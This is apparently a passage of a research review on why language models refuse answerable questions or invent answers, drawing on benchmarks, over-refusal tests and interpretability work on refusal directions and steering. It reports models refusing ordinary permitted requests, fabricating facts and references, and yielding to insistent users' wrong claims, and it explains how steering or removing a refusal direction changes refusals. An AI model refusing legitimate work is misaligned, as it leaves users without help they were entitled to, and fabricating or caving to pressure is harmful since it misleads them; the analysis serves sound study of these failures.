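A question with only two options can also hide a gap in the model's reasoning. In one example from FOLIO, the premises imply that Jack is human and state that he is "either a human or a phone". The model had to judge the claim that Jack is a thing and an iPhone. GPT-5.4-nano reasoned that nothing in the premises made Jack an iPhone, and chose "Uncertain". Without that option it answered "False", which the answer key marks as correct. Ling and colleagues treat this as the model withholding an answer it had. But the model had shown only that the claim did not follow from the premises,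 not that it was false. The claim is false only if "either…or" rules out being both, an inference the model never drew. If Jack could be both, "Uncertain" is correct.

Ling and colleagues asked the models to explain their refusals. In every combination of model and question set, at least 94.6% of the explanations were that the question was objectively unanswerable, rather than too difficult. These explanations were wrong, since all the questions had answers. However, a model that had mistakenly concluded that the facts were insufficient would give the same explanation, so this is not evidence that the models could have answered correctly.

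Ling and colleagues also used a small classifier to judge which conclusion each piece of the models' written reasoning supported. Across all the questions, the classifier failed to find the correct answer in 34.4% of cases without the "Unknown" option and 37.0% with it, a much smaller change than the drop in accuracy. On the refused questions, it found the correct answer in 40.6% of cases and the opposite answer in 37.4%. The split is nearly even, and Ling and colleagues accept that the classifier can't establish that the models had reached the right answer before refusing.

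### Whether the refused questions were harder

Ling and colleagues do not make the comparison, but their averages suggest that the refusals also followed the risk of error. The models answered about 66% of the refused questions correctly on the second attempt, compared with about 79% of the whole set when "Unknown" was not available. The refused questions were therefore harder than average, even after a prompt that should have made them easier.

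The published scores also allow an estimate of how often a model would have been right on the questions it refused. When GPT-5.4-nano could choose "Unknown" on FOLIO, it did so for 22.2% of questions and its accuracy fell by 12.2 points. If the option did not change how many of the other questions it got right, all the lost correct answers were among the refused questions, and it would have got 12.2 / 22.2, or 55%, of those right without the option. The table repeats this calculation for each model.

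| | Chose "Unknown" | Refused questions right without the option (estimate) | Right when answering with the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD** | 42% | 60% | 92% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano, FLD** | 69% | 56% | 76% |
| **Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD** | 39% | 58% | 88% |
| **DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO** | 19% | 60% | 94% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO** | 22% | 55% | 93% |
| **Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO** | 15% | 57% | 94% |

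In all six cases the models appear to have been little better than guessing on the questions they refused and far more accurate on those they answered. By the coin-toss formula, the models knew the answers to only about 15% of the refused questions, half of Ling and colleagues' estimate. These are inferences from averages, and confirming them would require results for individual questions.

Two other results from Ling and colleagues also suggest that refusals track the risk of error. Refusals rose with the number of steps needed to solve an FLD puzzle, with a rank correlation of 0.32. The models also chose "Unknown" for 85.1% of a separate group of questions that couldn't be answered from the facts given, compared with 34.5% of those that could. Ling and colleagues acknowledge both results but point out that refusal rates could exceed 20% even on puzzles with one to three steps.

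The study's best evidence for an effect of form comes from comparing the question sets. GPT-5.4-nano got 84% of the FOLIO questions right without the "Unknown" option, and chose that option for 22% when it was available. On LogiQA, a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, it got only 51% right but chose "Unknown" for under 6%. It refused far more often on the questions where it was less likely to be wrong. Risk can't explain that difference, but the two sets differ in content, instructions and format, so it is unclear which feature was responsible.

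These models' refusals therefore seem to depend partly on the risk of error and partly on the form of the question. The type of question and the prompt strongly affected how often the models refused, while risk affected which questions they refused within a set. The jump from no refusals to 34.5% is weak evidence by itself that form matters, because the models had no permitted way to refuse before. When a refusal option was always available, changing its label or position made little difference.

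The refusals were also fairly stable. When Ling and colleagues repeated each refused question three times, the models refused all three times in 66% of cases. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, increased refusals by at most 7.4 points.

Training and model size had larger effects. Ling and colleagues compared versions of Google's Gemma 4 before and after instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. In the two smaller sizes, tuning made the models more accurate but also more likely to choose "Unknown". On FLD, refusals rose by 0.8 to 1.5 points for each point of accuracy gained. In the two larger sizes, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, the tuned and untuned versions refused at nearly the same rate.

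Ling and colleagues also examined the internal activity of Olmo-3-7B, an open model with 33 layers. Adding the option to answer "Unknown" increased the log-odds of that answer in the last eight layers by an average of 13.9 in a version trained on example responses, 4.7 in the untuned version and 0.6 in a version trained only by reinforcement learning. They infer that training on examples teaches models to choose "Unknown" too readily, overriding answers formed in earlier layers. But the prompt with the option also included instructions on when to use it, so a model that follows instructions well should show some increase. They also did not check whether the earlier layers contained the correct answer.

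### Taking away the right answer

A different approach keeps the refusal option in every prompt and changes the risk. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this with ArcticAbstain, a test built from 194 questions about Arctic research. Each question has four possible answers and the option "I abstain from answering". In one version, one of the four answers is correct. In the other, a wrong answer replaces the correct one and nothing else changes. The form of the prompt barely changes, but the risk of error from choosing one of the four answers rises to 100%.

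Wilcox and colleagues asked each version three times in separate sessions. Removing the correct answer raised the refusal rate by only 5.05 percentage points on average across eight models from 2026.

| | Refusals, right answer present | Refusals, right answer removed |
|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT Astra** | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 41.3% | 47.5% |
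| **Claude Fable 5.1** | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| **Gemini 3.7 Flash** | 6.0% | 8.6% |
| **ChatGPT 5.6 Sol** | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| **ChatGPT 5.6 Terra** | 0.0% | 1.5% |

The increase was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable 5.1, after a correction for testing eight models. The differences between models were much larger than the effect of removing the answer.

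A model that can't recognize the right answer can't detect that it is missing, which could explain a small effect. But this does not fully explain the result for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol. Its published scores imply that Sol chose the right answer a little under 60% of the time when it was among the options. Even allowing for lucky guesses, Sol must have recognized many of the right answers, yet its refusals rose by only 1.9 points when those answers were removed. On most of those questions, it chose an answer it had passed over when the right one was available. The question set also has a weakness, because language models wrote and checked the questions and no Arctic scientist reviewed them.

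In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions from medical exams. They presented each question with and without an option to refuse, and varied the risk of error by including or removing details needed to reach the answer. They report that adding the option affected refusals and uncertainty more than removing the details did. The comparison is uneven for refusals, because a model with no option to refuse will have a refusal rate of zero whatever the question.

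In a sample of the incomplete questions that had a refusal option, annotators thought refusing was medically appropriate in 78% of cases, but the model refused in only 13% of those cases. When it did refuse, the annotators agreed 71% of the time. Like the Arctic results, this suggests that an increase in risk may produce few refusals even when refusing is an explicit option.

### Damaging the source text

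Many systems ask a model to answer from documents they supply, and flaws in those documents make errors more likely. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to the biology study of the same name, took 100 questions that all the leading models in the study could answer from a passage, then used language models to edit the questions and passages in 176 ways. The edits introduced ambiguities, contradictions, missing facts, false assumptions and two kinds of mismatch between the question and the passage.

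Each kind of flaw came in three strengths. A mild flaw left the question answerable, so refusing it was a mistake, while a medium or severe flaw made refusal the right response. In one set of 1,600 edited questions, refusals rose steadily with the strength of the flaw. The risk hypothesis predicts this, but a stronger flaw also changes the text more visibly, so refusals could have been tracking risk, form or both.

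The mildly flawed questions are more informative because the edits changed the text without removing the answer. GPT-4o refused over 60% of these questions, even though it could answer the original versions, which suggests that it responded to signs of a flaw and not just to whether it could still answer. Muhamed and colleagues did not run a forced-answer pass on the edited versions, which would have shown how far its accuracy fell.

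GPT-4o also missed only 4.3% of the cases where it should have refused. Models that wrongly refused more often tended to miss fewer necessary refusals (correlation −0.78). As with the prompts that Pan and colleagues varied, much of the difference between models may therefore come from how readily they refuse in general rather than how well they detect a flaw.

### Asking about things that do not exist

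In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested whether models refuse to describe things that do not exist. They combined parts of real names into more than 60,000 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and kept only those that never appeared in a very large collection of text. They then asked models about each name in several ways, including "What does X mean?", which assumes that X exists, and "Does X exist?", which does not.

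Six small open models made up information in 33.4% of their responses when asked what something meant and 16.2% when asked whether it existed. The gap was wider for some other models. On invented technical terms, GPT-OSS-20B at its low reasoning setting made up information in 55% of responses to questions about meaning and 4% of those about existence, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 35% and 3%. These models could often identify a term as unfamiliar, but did not use that to refuse when the question assumed the term existed.

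This rewording still changes the risk of error along with the form of the question, although the model's ignorance of X stays the same. The model can correctly answer "no" to "Does X exist?", which the benchmark counts as a refusal, but any definition it gives in answer to "What does X mean?" is an error.

Questions that assume X exists did not always lead to fabrication. Llama 3.1 8B invented information in under 1% of its responses to "When did the term X originate?", compared with 26% when asked what the term meant, although both questions assume that the term exists. Jung and Gonen suggest that a request for a date leaves less room for a plausible invention than a request for an explanation. For made-up names of events, places and creative works, Gemini 2.5 Pro invented information in 29% of its responses, whether the question was about existence or meaning.

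They also used the same question templates to ask about real things, which changes the risk while keeping most of the wording fixed. Most of the models refused more often for invented names than for common real ones, as expected if refusals track risk. But the models with the lowest fabrication rates, Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen models, also tended to refuse more questions about real things, so some of their apparent reliability may come from a general readiness to refuse.

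### An earlier answer or an insistent user

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) reports the closest published test to the ideal experiment. The researchers tested four open models: Qwen3.5, Nemotron, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss. Each model first answered a set of difficult research questions from memory. For every question a model got wrong, the researchers combined four levels of evidence with four versions of the conversation, giving 26,665 test conditions in total.

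The evidence could be absent, on topic but unhelpful, partly relevant, or complete enough to contain the answer. The conversation either included no earlier answer or repeated the model's own wrong answer. That wrong answer appeared as the model's tentative guess, the model's confident statement, or a claim by a user who was certain of it and asked for confirmation.

Better evidence lowers the risk of error, and three of the models refused less as the evidence improved. Averaged over the versions of the conversation, Gemma's refusal rate was 57.8% with unhelpful documents, 42.6% with partly relevant ones and 1.3% with complete evidence. Qwen3.5's rate fell from 41.8% to 27.9% to 1.3%, and gpt-oss's from 31.9% to 21.2% to 2.4%. Nemotron almost never refused, whatever the evidence.

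The conversation also affected refusal rates when the evidence stayed the same. With unhelpful documents, a confident earlier answer lowered Gemma's refusal rate by 31.9 points. An insistent user barely changed Gemma's rate, but raised gpt-oss's by 41.3 points and Qwen3.5's by 21.1.

Changes in the risk of error can't explain these shifts, because that risk was already close to 100%. Gemma got about 95% of the questions right with complete evidence but almost none with the unhelpful documents, so nearly any answer it gave in place of a refusal was wrong. Of 383 questions that Gemma refused when the conversation contained no earlier answer, it still refused 190 after the confident statement, repeated that statement's wrong answer for 160, and gave a different wrong answer for 31.

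Pressure from the user could also cause refusals when the risk of error was low. With complete evidence, gpt-oss got 94.9% of the questions right and refused 0.4%. When the user insisted on a wrong answer, its accuracy fell to 82.4% and its refusals rose to 8.3%. The passages still contained the answer, so many of the extra refusals were probably over-refusals.

Simply having documents to read may also have affected refusals. When the conversation included an earlier answer but no documents, Gemma refused only 8.5% of the time. With an earlier answer and unhelpful documents, it refused about half the time, although it was almost certain to be wrong in both cases. Some of this gap arises because Pagadala and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered from memory instead of refusing.

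These results are strong evidence that refusals can change without a change in risk, but they do not isolate the effect of wording. An earlier answer adds information, and a model might reasonably treat a confident statement as a sign that the answer is correct. The insistent message differs from the others in its speaker, wording and request for confirmation. Declining to confirm the claim can also count as a refusal, which may explain part of the increase. Pagadala and colleagues collected only one response per condition, so their data can't show how consistently a model refuses a particular question.

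## Why models decline easy questions

In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused a request for studies on the recommended interval between COVID vaccines, treating it as a request for medical advice. The request comes from *FactBench*, for which Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 1,000 requests from real conversations with chatbots. They inspected Gemini's refusals by hand and judged the reason invalid in 25% of them. In 49% of these unnecessary refusals, Gemini had overestimated the risk of spreading misinformation, and in 29% it had overestimated an ethical or legal risk.

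The percentages are based on few cases. Gemini refused nearly 10% of the 532 hardest requests and a smaller share of the rest, so it refused fewer than 100 in total. At most about 25 of those refusals were invalid.

A refusal with an invalid reason can still prevent an error. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues chose requests that had drawn false or unverifiable statements from other models. A request for studies, for example, can lead a model to make up references. When a user asked for restaurants in the Chinese city of Fuzhou, Gemini asked for more details, which counted as a refusal, while GPT-4o made up a list of recommendations. Without a forced-answer pass, we can't tell how many of Gemini's invalid refusals withheld a correct answer.

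### Alarming words in harmless questions

Gemini had no "Unknown" option to choose, unlike the models that Ling and colleagues tested, so something in the request probably set off the refusal, possibly a word that often appears in harmful requests. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, tests whether such words trigger refusals. It uses 250 handwritten prompts that are safe but look unsafe, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues, applies the same idea to about 80,000 prompts, including a hard set of 1,319.

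*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son et al.) reports that two small models from 2024, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, refused 26% and 35% of the safe prompts in XSTest. Commercial models now refuse almost none of them. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models in August 2026 on the prompts from XSTest, the hard set of OR-Bench, and FalseReject, a newer test of the same kind. A response counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies agreed that it was one.

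| | XSTest | OR-Bench, hard set | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| **GPT-5 mini** | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

Developers have had years to train models on prompts like those in XSTest, and the models that score low on it still refuse many prompts in newer tests. The low scores therefore don't mean that over-refusal has gone away. But the tests rely on their creators' labels of what is safe, and none includes a run in which the model must answer every question.

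Some refusals also come from a separate classifier that Anthropic runs, which can stop a request before or during the response. It blocked a further 17.4% of the hard OR-Bench prompts sent to Opus 5, accounting for almost three-quarters of the refusals a user would have seen on that set. The other models had few or no such blocks.

A high refusal rate on these tests suggests that alarming words contribute to refusals, but the prompts could share other features that also contribute. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, tested the effect of single words in eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They took hard OR-Bench prompts that a model refused and replaced one influential word with a synonym not associated with harm. This lowered refusals by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word in the same prompts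 changed refusals by at most 2 points.

This is good evidence for an effect of form, because the request stayed the same. Its main weakness is that language models, not people, checked whether each synonym preserved the meaning. The effect was also modest in some models, so single words can't explain most of their refusals.

Zhang and colleagues also added words to harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost always answered. They chose the ten words that shifted the model's internal activity most strongly towards refusal. These raised its refusal rate by 37 percentage points more than neutral words did. The most powerful words were mainly sexual terms, slurs and terms for violent crime. In almost all the refusals, the model addressed the added word as part of the request. The word may therefore have changed what the model took the request to be, so this test isolates the effect of form less well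 than the synonym test.

Training can teach a model to associate a particular word with refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained five versions of a model on the same 256 harmful requests, with responses that explained what was wrong with each request. For each version, they chose a different word ("drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot") and added an explicit refusal only to the roughly 51 responses whose requests contained it. When the researchers tested the models on harmless requests containing these words, each version had become less willing to answer requests with its own word, while its behaviour on the others stayed largely the same.

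In learning to refuse harmful requests, the models had thus also learned to refuse harmless ones with the same word. A model could refuse the ammonia question for this reason.

### Questions about named people

A person's name can have a similar effect. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) analysed how 14 models, mostly from 2024, responded in up to six languages to "Tell me about" followed by the name of one of 2,371 political figures. All the figures had Wikipedia articles in all six languages, so basic facts about them were easy to check. The models refused in 3.3% of 156,486 responses, and another 8.8% did not match the person's Wikipedia article.

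Models varied widely around this average. Some refused or omitted information much more often when asked about political figures from their developer's own country. Lack of knowledge probably does not explain this, since a model is likely to have seen plenty of text about those politicians. Moderation rules are a more plausible explanation, and some of the refusals were error messages or stock replies that Noels and colleagues attribute to filters outside the model.

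Changing only the name in a question can change whether a model answers it. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) reports that Claude 3 Haiku refused to estimate Kamala Harris's favourability in polls but gave an estimate for Donald Trump. This is a single case, and the two questions may not have been equally hard for the model.

Privacy rules can cause a model to refuse easy questions. According to *ToolSmith* (2026), GPT-5 declined to identify people in photographs even when the answer was a widely published fact about a public figure. The graders marked these refusals as wrong answers, and on some tests GPT-5 scored below Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model. Its low score on those tests is weak evidence of how often it would have been wrong if it had answered.

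### A direction for refusal

Researchers can look for the link between a prompt and a refusal in the model's internal activity. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every piece of the text. We can treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A refusal direction is the difference between the average activations for prompts the model refuses and those for matched prompts it answers:

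*d* = mean of *h*(refused prompts) − mean of *h*(answered prompts)

Here *h* is the list of activations at one layer, usually at the end of the prompt. The more a new prompt's activations point along *d*, the more they resemble those of the refused prompts. But *d* includes every average difference between the two groups, even those unrelated to refusal. If all the refused prompts were long and all the answered ones short, *d* would partly represent length.

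Researchers test whether a direction affects refusals or is only correlated with them by changing the model's activations along it, which is called steering, and observing the responses. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that adding a direction computed from harmful and harmless requests could make a model refuse harmless ones.

Zhang and colleagues used the same idea to trace the effect of single words. They paired 24 alarming words with neutral ones, such as "bomb" with "garden", appended them to 96 prompts, and averaged the differences in activations. On Qwen3.5-4B, the difference at the word itself was mostly specific to that word and barely predicted refusal. By the end of the prompt, different alarming words had shifted the activations in similar directions, and the size of the shift did predict refusal.

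Adding the direction raised refusals by 4 to 39 points across all eight models, while adding random directions of the same size had almost no effect. This is evidence that the direction helps cause refusals. It also helps explain the results with synonyms. The more a substitution reduced activity along the direction, the more refusals tended to fall, with rank correlations between 0.31 and 0.80. A word can therefore make a model more likely to refuse even if it has no bearing on whether the model knows the answer.

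### Whether ignorance and harm share a direction

An easy factual question could also draw a refusal if the model represents "I don't know this" and "I shouldn't answer this" in overlapping ways. Son and colleagues tested for such an overlap with 213 sets of four matched questions. One set asks how to find a phone number for each of the following:

| | Should be refused | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
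| **Knowledge** | A character in a made-up novel | The Library of Congress |
| **Safety** | A named resident of the user's apartment building | The building's management office |

Subtracting the controls from the refused questions gives one refusal direction for knowledge and another for safety. Son and colleagues compared the two using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. They studied Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, along with a version of each that they had trained further in both kinds of refusal. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, the similarity ranged from 0.70 to 0.79. It was 0.78 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.72 for Gemma-3-12B, two newer models.

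Son and colleagues also split each direction into a shared part and a part specific to its type. The shared part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95, where the whole direction has length 1. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the length follows from the similarity *c* by the formula √((1 + *c*)/2), which gives 0.71 even for two unrelated directions.

The matching may also have inflated the similarity. In the example, both refused questions ask for a person's number and both controls ask for an institution's. The instructions for writing the controls favoured public institutions in both cases, so part of the shared direction may represent the difference between obscure or private targets and public ones. Son and colleagues checked that the shared question templates did not explain the similarity, but a common difference between the refused questions and their controls could still contribute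 to it.

Itai and colleagues found much less overlap. They computed directions for unclear, unanswerable and harmful requests from 64 pairs each, like the pairs about *Casino Royale* and *Pride and Prejudice*. In Qwen3-4B, the most effective directions for unanswerable and harmful requests had a similarity of 0.19, compared with 0.16 for unclear and unanswerable requests and 0.09 for unclear and harmful ones. These values are small but well above the magnitude of about 0.02 typical of two random directions in a space with 2,560 dimensions.

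Differences in the prompts are a likely reason for the gap between the two studies. Son and colleagues matched the topic and wording of the knowledge and safety questions, so the two directions have more in common from the start. Itai and colleagues drew their prompts from different sources, such as trivia questions and harmful instructions. They also compared directions from slightly different layers. Both studies found some overlap, but the amount seems to depend heavily on the prompts.

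### An uneven overlap

The overlap also appears to be lopsided. Son and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that take the model's activations as input, to separate refused questions from their controls, a task where guessing would be right half the time. A probe trained on the safety questions was 80% to 86% accurate on the knowledge questions, but one trained on the knowledge questions was only 58% to 63% accurate on the safety questions.

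The knowledge probes were about 95% accurate on their own type of question, but they may have relied on something specific to it, such as whether the model recognises a name, which wouldn't help them detect a request for a neighbour's phone number. A low score on the other type could also mean that the two types shared a signal but the probe's cut-off was in the wrong place. The probes are also the researchers' own tools, so their success doesn't show that the model uses the same information to decide whether to refuse.

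Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason. They examined which words the directions in the last layer made more likely. The direction shared by both types of refusal favoured general refusal words such as "sorry" and "regret", while the difference between the two types separated words like "presently" from words like "illegal" and "privacy". The two types diverged clearly only in the final layers.

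If this account is right, the reason a model gives for refusing may not reliably indicate what triggered the refusal. But activations usually grow larger in later layers, which could make the late divergence look sharper than it is. The probes could also partly distinguish the types from the early layers on.

### Steering across grounds

If the overlap affects behaviour, steering along the direction for one ground of refusal should change refusals on another. Son and colleagues added the knowledge and safety directions to the activations for control questions, which the models normally answered. Refusals generally rose for both types of question, strongly in Llama but only slightly in Gemma. In one of their examples, adding the part specific to knowledge led the model to talk about missing information, while adding the part specific to safety led it to talk about harm.

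They counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and "unfortunately", which miscounts responses that decline and then answer. Jordan found that a similar method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% from the judges.

Itai and colleagues used a judge model instead and tested all three grounds. Adding a direction in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B raised refusals of answerable questions for every ground, while random directions had no effect. The effects across grounds were again uneven:

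- Changing the direction for unclear questions affected refusals of unanswerable questions but not of harmful requests.
- Changing the direction for unanswerable questions affected refusals on both other grounds.
- Changing the direction for harmful requests also affected refusals on both other grounds.

In one example, Qwen3-4B said it did not recall a character whose name the researchers had made up. When they reduced activity along the harm direction, the model falsely named an actress who had played the part, even though the question had nothing to do with harm. The reverse could also happen, with a prompt that raises activity along the harm direction making the model decline to state a fact it knows.

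### Training one kind of refusal changes the other

Son and colleagues also trained versions of their three models on only one kind of refusal, which is closer than steering to what developers do. The safety training taught the models to refuse harmful requests but still answer harmless ones that looked alarming. Refusals fell on the safe XSTest prompts in all three models but rose on ordinary trivia questions. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

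| | Trivia refusals | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B** | +15.1 | −14.6 | −0.6 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | +15.5 | −5.8 | −9.7 |
| **Gemma-2-9B** | +29.7 | −22.7 | −7.0 |

Llama's extra refusals almost entirely replaced correct answers. Before the training, 24% of its answers were wrong, so refusing at random would have removed more errors. Gemma's extra refusals removed errors at about the rate random refusals would have, and only Qwen refused mainly questions it had been getting wrong. Llama and Gemma also became clearly less accurate on a general knowledge test, so some of the lost correct answers may reflect lost knowledge rather than over-refusal.

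Training the models to refuse questions they could not answer raised Llama's refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 26% to 60%, and Qwen's from 35% to 55%. Gemma's fell from 83% to 69%, but its starting figure is doubtful. Before the training, Gemma was recorded as refusing a larger share of safe prompts than of unsafe ones, which suggests a measurement problem.

A shared direction could explain these changes, but so could a general increase in the tendency to refuse. Son and colleagues did not test whether the new refusals depended on activity along that direction.

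### From possible spillover to an everyday refusal

The evidence from models' internal activations comes from fairly small open models, because outside researchers can't inspect the activations of most commercial ones. Itai and colleagues used two models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and Son and colleagues used none above 12 billion. Larger models may separate the grounds for refusal more clearly.

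The prompts were also unusually clear-cut. Son and colleagues kept a set of four prompts only if all six models refused both questions they should refuse and answered both controls. This makes the directions easier to compare, but it excludes every question that any of these models needlessly refused. The work on single words did include needless refusals, but of alarming-looking prompts in general rather than factual questions with known answers.

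To show that spillover caused a refusal like Gemini's, researchers would need to compare matched wordings of the vaccine question, as in the ideal experiment described earlier. They would have to show that the original wording raises activity along the safety direction and that this increase causes the refusal. This still wouldn't explain refusals that originate outside the model's activations, such as when a separate classifier blocks a request to Opus 5.

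## Why models invent answers to hard questions

In the stationmaster example, the model lacks the fact but gives a firm answer anyway, which is the reverse of a needless refusal. Language models tend to guess like this because they first learn to continue text, and a sentence that begins "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" normally ends with a sport. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, completed that sentence with "Pickleball", though it had no information about anyone of that name. When asked as a chat assistant which sport Batkin plays, it replied that it could find no record of such a sports figure.

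The comparison comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), published on Anthropic's research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. The paper investigates what mechanism later training adds to prevent such guesses, and why it sometimes fails.

### Refusal as the default

Researchers broke the model's activations into features, which are patterns of activity that tend to go with a recognisable topic or function, and traced how features strengthen or suppress one another. One group, the "can't answer" features, is active when the assistant questions a premise or says it lacks information. The chat format itself activates this group, so the model starts out biased toward refusing any request. Features that respond to unfamiliar names strengthen this bias.

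A familiar name has the opposite effect. When the user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features related to Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the same "known" features for the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

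This arrangement can produce a fabrication when the name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. In the paper's example, the user asks for one paper written by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher:

1. The chat format activates the "can't answer" features, as it does for any question.
2. Karpathy's name activates several of the "known" features, though more weakly than Jordan's name does.
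3. Those features suppress the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features, so the model does not refuse.
4. The model then has to name a paper, and it chooses one that fits Karpathy's field. It gives "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous deep learning paper that Karpathy did not write.

On this account, the name alone is enough to stop the refusal, whether or not the model can recall a title. The researchers tested this by suppressing the "known" features, and the model refused when they suppressed them enough. The model had also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, but it made one up when they activated these features.

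Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes such failures as cases where Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. The Karpathy example is more troubling because the model evidently had his field right and was missing only the particular fact.

The experiments used a few prompts and one model. The interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity. Activating the "unknown name" features was also not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question, and the researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their experiments support the claim that recognising a name can cause a fabrication, but they don't measure how many fabrications arise this way.

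### The signal for a familiar name

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) had already found a similar signal in smaller open models, mainly Google's Gemma 2. The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they left out names with exactly one right answer.

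They then looked for directions in the activations that separated the two groups. One direction was active almost only for known names, such as "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another almost only for unknown ones, such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". This held for all four kinds of name.

Adding the "unknown" direction made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question about unknown names, and removing that direction from the model's weights greatly reduced its refusals. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In one example, the model declined to give the birth date of a made-up player called Wilson Brown, but strengthening the "known" direction made it reply that he was a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994.

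The researchers found the directions in a version of Gemma without chat training, but the same directions controlled refusals in the chat version. Chat training therefore seems to have linked refusal to a recognition signal the model already had.

The same signal also affects recall. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" direction, the later parts of the model that normally retrieve facts about a name drew less on that name. Weak recognition can therefore make a model both more likely to refuse and more likely to be wrong if it answers. As a result, refusals and errors can be correlated even if the model doesn't estimate its risk of error on the particular question.

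Gemma also had a signal that tracked the risk of error more closely. Among the questions that a small chat version answered, activity along a third direction separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. That is near the bottom of the range for the confidence signals that Yona and colleagues reviewed, but the signal helps identify errors in answers the model gave instead of refusing.

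*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) repeats the steering test on a newer model, Gemma-4-12B. Shifting the activations towards "unfamiliar" made the model refuse every question about well-known athletes, while shifting them towards "familiar" stopped it refusing questions about obscure and invented ones. Without steering, the model consistently refused questions about seven of 42 well-known athletes, mostly those whose names registered as less familiar. Over-refusal can therefore occur when the familiarity signal is too low, and fabrication when it is too high.

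### A late push towards refusal

Many questions that a model should refuse contain no unfamiliar name, so recognition can't be the whole explanation. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines the choice between answering and refusing more generally. The researchers tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. Their three question sets mix answerable questions with ones that have no definite answer, come with a passage that lacks the answer, or need a document the researchers removed.

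Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible opening a score. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest-scoring opening that would begin an answer, such as "According to", and the highest-scoring one that would begin a refusal, such as "Unanswerable". The difference between the scores is the margin:

Δ = *z*(best opening for an answer) − *z*(best opening for a refusal)

A positive margin favours answering and a negative one favours refusing. In 97.6% of cases, the sign matched what the model then did.

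The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for Qwen 9B to 41% for Gemma 4B.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the margin to a small share of each model's components (a median of 5.2%). The components that favour answering tend to come earlier in the model than those that favour refusing. Through the first 80% of the layers, the balance moved towards answering, even on questions that the model eventually refused. It swung towards refusal only in the remaining layers, and on the questions that the model wrongly answered, the swing came too late or was too weak.

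To check what the components do, the researchers amplified each group by up to three times:

| | Answerable questions refused | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| **No change** | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| **Amplify components that favour answering** | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| **Amplify components that favour refusing** | 41.5% | 19.7% |

Each intervention reduced one kind of mistake and increased the other by about as much. Amplifying the components that favour refusing made the models refuse more often, but no more accurately. Even when these components were amplified a thousandfold, the models still answered a good share of the unanswerable questions, whereas strongly amplifying the components that favour answering almost eliminated needless refusals.

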